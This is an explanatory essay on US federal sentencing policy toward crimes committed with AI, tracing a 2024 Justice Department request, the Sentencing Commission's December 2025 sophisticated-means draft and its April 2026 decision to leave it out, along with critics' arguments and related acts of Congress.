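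The prosecutor stressed that Smith had run the scheme for years and lied when streaming services questioned him, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). Judge Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and referred to its length and the millions of dollars stolen. In the remarks Cooke quotes, the judge did not attribute any part of the sentence to AI. He may have said more at the hearing, and one case cannot establish what other courts have done.

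The 46-month figure is the bottom of the range for a first offender at level 23, which suggests that prosecutors wanted a sentence within that range and did not ask Koeltl to go above it because of AI. One calculation that leads to level 23 starts at 6, the base level for a fraud charge with a five-year maximum. A loss of $8 million added 18 levels under the table then in force, sophisticated means would add two, and a guilty plea usually takes off three. Other combinations also lead to 23, so the figure does not prove that prosecutors used the sophisticated-means enhancement.

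A judge's overall view of a case can easily outweigh the enhancement. Koeltl's sentence was 28 months below the prosecutors' minimum, while moving a first offender from level 21 to level 23 adds only nine months to the bottom of the range.

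## Did the federal sentencing guidelines change?

In July 2024, the Justice Department asked for a sentencing rule on AI, and the Sentencing Commission published a related draft rule in December 2025. The amendments the Commission announced in April 2026 did not include it, and judges still have no enhancement specifically for AI.

### The July 2024 letter

Monaco had promised at Oxford to seek reform if the existing enhancements proved inadequate. On 15 July 2024 the department's Criminal Division asked for reform in a letter to Judge Carlton Reeves, the Commission's chair. The letter was both the department's annual report on the guidelines, required by federal law, and its reply to the Commission's call for ideas about its next priorities.

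The Department of Justice (2024) devoted about a page to AI, writing that it can make crimes easier to commit, increase the harm they do and help offenders delay or avoid detection. It was especially worried about cybercrime and election security, where the damage can go beyond the individual victims. It recommended that the Commission consider a Chapter Three adjustment for defendants who used AI to commit a crime, prepare for it or try to avoid arrest.

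The department thought the existing enhancements were too narrow because they depend on the type of crime, the sophistication of the conduct or the offender's skill. The new adjustment would have covered every federal crime, no matter how simple the use of AI or how unskilled the user, and so would have reached the amateur hackers Monaco had warned about.

It would also have gone well beyond her pledge, which covered crimes that the misuse of AI had made "significantly more dangerous". The department quoted that test as background but left it out of the rule it requested. The rule would have applied to a defendant who used AI even if the AI did not make the crime worse.

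The department had a practical reason to prefer a simple test. Elsewhere in the letter, it complained that courts had applied a new two-level fentanyl enhancement to only one defendant in its first two months. It blamed the requirement that the dealer had "represented" or "marketed" fake pills as genuine, because dealers know to avoid making that claim. Two months is a short period to judge by, but prosecutors could reasonably worry that a complicated AI rule would also rarely be applied.

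The department gave less evidence for the AI rule than for its other requests. To support tougher penalties for devices that turn pistols into machine guns, it cited a 570% rise between 2017 and 2021 in the number federal agents had collected. For AI, it cited no figures or criminal cases and relied on Monaco's speech to describe the dangers. It did not define AI or suggest how many offense levels to add. The department accepted that AI's impact needed further study but wanted to send "a valuable early signal" in the meantime.

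White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement* noted that the Commission did not have to agree, and that it was unclear whether the commissioners or the courts would find such a broad rule just and proportionate.

### From AI to sophistication

Each year, the Commission adopts priorities in August, usually publishes draft amendments over the winter and sends the final ones to Congress by 1 May. They take effect on 1 November unless Congress blocks them.

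The U.S. Sentencing Commission did not take up the request in August 2024. It had received more than 1,200 pages of suggestions, which it grouped into six broad themes in its *Federal Register Notice of Final 2024-2025 Priorities* (2024), including simpler guidelines, less unnecessary imprisonment and public safety. The Commission did not mention AI. An AI rule could have fitted under public safety, but it would have worked against the first two themes.

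A year later, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2025-2026 Priorities* (2025) listed sophisticated means as the seventh of 12 priorities. The Commission planned to examine the subject and consider a new Chapter Three adjustment for sophistication in preparing a crime, committing it or evading detection. The Justice Department had named the same three stages in 2024, but for AI rather than sophistication.

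The Justice Department probably prompted the U.S. Sentencing Commission to include sophisticated means and human smuggling in its final list of priorities in August 2025. The Commission's *Sample of Public Comment Received on Proposed Priorities* (2025) sorts July's comments under ten headings, none of which concerns either subject. The department also commented, and it had asked for changes to the smuggling rules the year before.

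The Justice Department's request seems to have changed, however. In 2024 the department wanted an AI rule separate from the existing enhancements for sophisticated conduct. In December 2025 the U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that the department had asked it to consider merging those enhancements into a broader Chapter Three adjustment. The Commission did not mention AI when it described this newer request. Under the Trump administration, the department appears to have sought a wider rule on sophistication, although it may have offered AI as an example.

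The department's latest guidance for companies is consistent with that. On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department repeatedly stressed that it would not create a new legal regime for AI compliance and prosecution. The department still promised to investigate and prosecute AI misconduct.

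### The December 2025 draft

The Commission published two versions of its proposal. Option 1 was a new guideline, §3C1.5, that would add two offense levels for any federal crime in which the offender used sophisticated means. It would replace the five existing enhancements for sophisticated conduct in fraud, tax and money-laundering cases. Option 2 would keep those five enhancements but give them the same new definition.

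The U.S. Sentencing Commission defined sophisticated means as committing or concealing a crime with "a greater level of complexity than typical" for that kind of crime. It listed using "advanced or emerging technologies" as one way to reach that level, but did not name AI. The Commission asked whether such technology should count only if offenders used it in ways that everyday users do not, or only if they used it in a more specialized, elaborate or unusual way than an ordinary user would.

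| | Department's request, July 2024 | Draft §3C1.5, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Using AI to commit a crime, prepare for it or avoid arrest | Committing or concealing a crime in an unusually complex way, with or without new technology |
| Scope | All federal crimes | All federal crimes, with possible exceptions |
| Sophistication | Not required | Required |
| Size | Not stated | Two levels, possibly with a minimum of level 12 |

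Asking a chatbot to write one fraudulent email would have met the department's test but probably not the Commission's, while threatening a witness through an elaborate network of cloned voices could have met both.

As more people use AI, a rule triggered by any use of it would cover more crimes, while the Commission's draft would cover fewer uses, because a use that is unusual one year may be ordinary two years later.

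The draft was harsher than current law in one respect. Courts now require especially complex or intricate conduct, while the draft would have required only conduct more complex than typical. The Commission's limits on technology addressed complaints that judges were applying the enhancement too broadly, but the lower standard could have extended the enhancement to other defendants who used no advanced technology.

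The possible minimum of level 12 would have had the largest effect on minor crimes. A first offender at level 6 has a recommended range of zero to six months and can receive probation. With the minimum, the same person would go up six levels instead of two, to a range of 10 to 16 months. Fraud defendants already face this minimum, and Option 1 could have extended it to every kind of crime.

### Would a technology rule cover too much?

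One objection to the department's 2024 request is that it could cover trivial uses of AI, since so much everyday software now contains it. A bank robber who planned a route with a map application, or a fraudster who corrected a letter with a grammar checker, may have used AI to prepare a crime. The department could reply that it had only asked the Commission to consider a rule, and that the Commission would have written a definition. Prosecutors could also overlook trivial uses, but that offers defendants limited protection, because a judge has to calculate the guideline range correctly whatever the prosecutor prefers.

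The December draft avoided most of this problem, but critics still thought its wording was too loose. *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, gave the definition "two cheers" and objected to its phrase about advanced or emerging technologies. The foundation thought the phrase was aimed at AI. If so, it wanted the Commission to name AI and explain why AI makes a difference. A rule about AI would go out of date, but the foundation preferred that to an open-ended rule that might one day punish a fraudster for driving a newly fuel-efficient car.

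The car example is an unfair criticism of the draft, which required unusual complexity and treated technology as one way of achieving it. Driving an efficient car to a crime is not complex. But the foundation was right that the Commission had not explained why new technology deserved a special mention, since a court could consider how complex a crime was without such a mention.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) opposed the new definition altogether. In its *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026), the group argued that nobody has established how complex a typical fraud is, so judges would have no standard to measure against and similar defendants would receive different sentences. A defendant would also have little data to show that a method was common.

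NACDL also doubted that judges could decide what counts as emerging technology. It noted that the average federal judge was about 68 in 2024, while the median defendant sentenced to prison in 2021 was 35. The age gap is a weak argument, since judges regularly decide technical questions with help from experts. A more serious problem is the lack of a baseline for how much complexity is typical. The U.S. Sentencing Commission had itself asked whether it should provide one, and what guidance it should give on emerging technologies.

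### Does sophistication make a crime worse?

NACDL argued that an unusual use of technology shows an offender's creativity, not greater guilt. It considered two people who intend to steal the same amount equally culpable, even if one has a cleverer method. The Washington Legal Foundation disagreed. It thought sophisticated means justify a longer sentence when they increase the scale of a crime or make it harder to detect, because such a crime does more damage or is more likely to go unpunished.

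The foundation's argument is stronger, though the draft only partly followed it. The Commission wrote that offenders "often" use sophisticated means to increase scale or avoid detection, but it did not require either effect. A defendant could have received the increase for a complicated scheme that was small and easy to discover.

Under the draft, a court could also count the same harm twice, because the loss table already covers any extra money that AI helps a fraudster steal. The draft barred courts from adding levels for both special skill and sophisticated means if both rested only on the same conduct. It set similar limits for obstruction of justice and fraud from abroad, but none for financial loss.

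Supporters of an increase could answer that the loss table doesn't account for how hard a fraud was to discover. The guidelines also allow several increases for the same conduct unless they say otherwise. These are good reasons for an increase in some cases, but not in every case where AI was present.

NACDL argued that if sophistication deserves more punishment, Congress should create an aggravated version of the crime that prosecutors must prove to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. It cited *Erlinger v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court required a jury to decide certain facts about a defendant's earlier crimes. But that case concerned a law that raises the minimum and maximum sentence, and an advisory guideline raises neither. NACDL's proposal would give defendants more protection, but current law does not require it.

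### Would longer sentences deter AI crime?

The department argued that an early increase would warn people who were thinking of misusing AI. The warning only works if those people hear about it, and few criminals read the sentencing guidelines. The department recognized this problem in its fentanyl proposals, where it asked the Commission to publicize tougher rules through a public service announcement, but it did not ask for one about AI.

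Longer terms may not deter people at all. The National Research Council's 2014 review of American imprisonment found that making already long sentences longer adds little deterrence. The Sentencing Project (2026), which campaigns for less imprisonment, cited that review in its comments on the 2026 amendments. The group urged the Commission to recommend prison for as few people as public safety allows, and warned that the guidelines were already too complex.

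The department could have made a stronger argument from its observation that AI helps offenders avoid detection. If fewer offenders are caught, heavier penalties for those who are might restore some of the lost deterrence. But that argument would justify an increase only for using AI to hide a crime, and it assumes that offenders consider the length of a sentence they don't expect to serve. Better detection would address the problem more directly.

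### What the Commission decided

The comment period closed on 10 February 2026, and the Commission held public hearings on 17 February and 9 March. The department's Criminal Division and the federal public defenders commented on the December proposals, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Comment on Proposed 2026 Amendments* (2026). The department also has a non-voting seat on the Commission.

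The Commission needs three votes to publish a draft and four to adopt one. On 16 April 2026 it unanimously adopted a package of amendments. The highlights listed in its announcement included an inflation adjustment for economic crimes, clearer guidance on choosing between prison and probation, and simpler rules for defendants convicted of several crimes (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). They did not include the new §3C1.5 or the new definition of sophisticated means.

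The list covers only highlights, but it would probably have included a new adjustment for every federal crime. The Commission gave no reason in the announcement for dropping the idea. It presented the package as an effort to simplify the guidelines, and adding an adjustment with a disputed definition would not have suited that aim. It sent the amendments to Congress on 30 April with an effective date of 1 November, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026).

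In the same package, the Commission deleted an older technology rule along with more than two dozen other rarely used provisions, according to the official text of the amendments from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The rule had added 10 offense levels when someone used a computer to publish private information about people such as federal officers and jurors. No court had applied it in the previous five fiscal years. A narrow AI rule could also have gone unused and been deleted, depending on how often prosecutors charged the crimes it covered.

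The Commission did not return to the subject in August 2026. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) mentions neither AI nor sophisticated means. The main priorities for the next cycle are a broad review of the guidelines before their 40th anniversary and a review of the Commission's own procedures. The department could raise AI again during the broad review, and the Commission left room for "other miscellaneous issues".

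The current definition of sophisticated means also faces some uncertainty because it appears in the official commentary, not in the guideline itself. In October 2026, the Supreme Court heard a case about how far judges must defer to such commentary. The justices seemed skeptical of the argument against deference, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Both versions of the December draft would have avoided the issue by moving the definition into the guidelines.

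### What Congress can do

Congress can pass a law requiring the Commission to act, as it recently did for drones, but no such law supported the department's request on AI. The SAFER SKIES Act, signed in December 2025, directed the Commission to provide heavier penalties for certain crimes involving drones. The Commission published a draft the following April, adopted it on 27 August 2026, and expects the change to take effect on 15 March 2027 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026).

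Congress can also create new crimes, as it did in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The act sets the same maximum sentence for publishing a fake intimate image as for publishing a real one, but a lower maximum for threatening to publish a fake. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the maximum for a threat is 18 months for a fake image of an adult and two years for a real one. If the image shows a minor, the maximums are 30 months and three years, respectively. Congress thus made the use of AI part of some crimes without treating it as a reason for a longer sentence.

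Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in late 2025 to raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud committed with AI. A higher maximum would have a limited effect in most cases, because the guidelines usually recommend sentences well below the current maximum. It would matter more to a defendant like Michael Smith, whose charge carried a maximum of five years.

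At a July 2025 House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on criminal uses of AI, the ACLU (2025) urged lawmakers to protect civil liberties in their response. By September 2026 Congress was mostly arguing about the safety of the most advanced AI systems. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills that month, while other members introduced a new wave of AI legislation. Any bill on AI fraud still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
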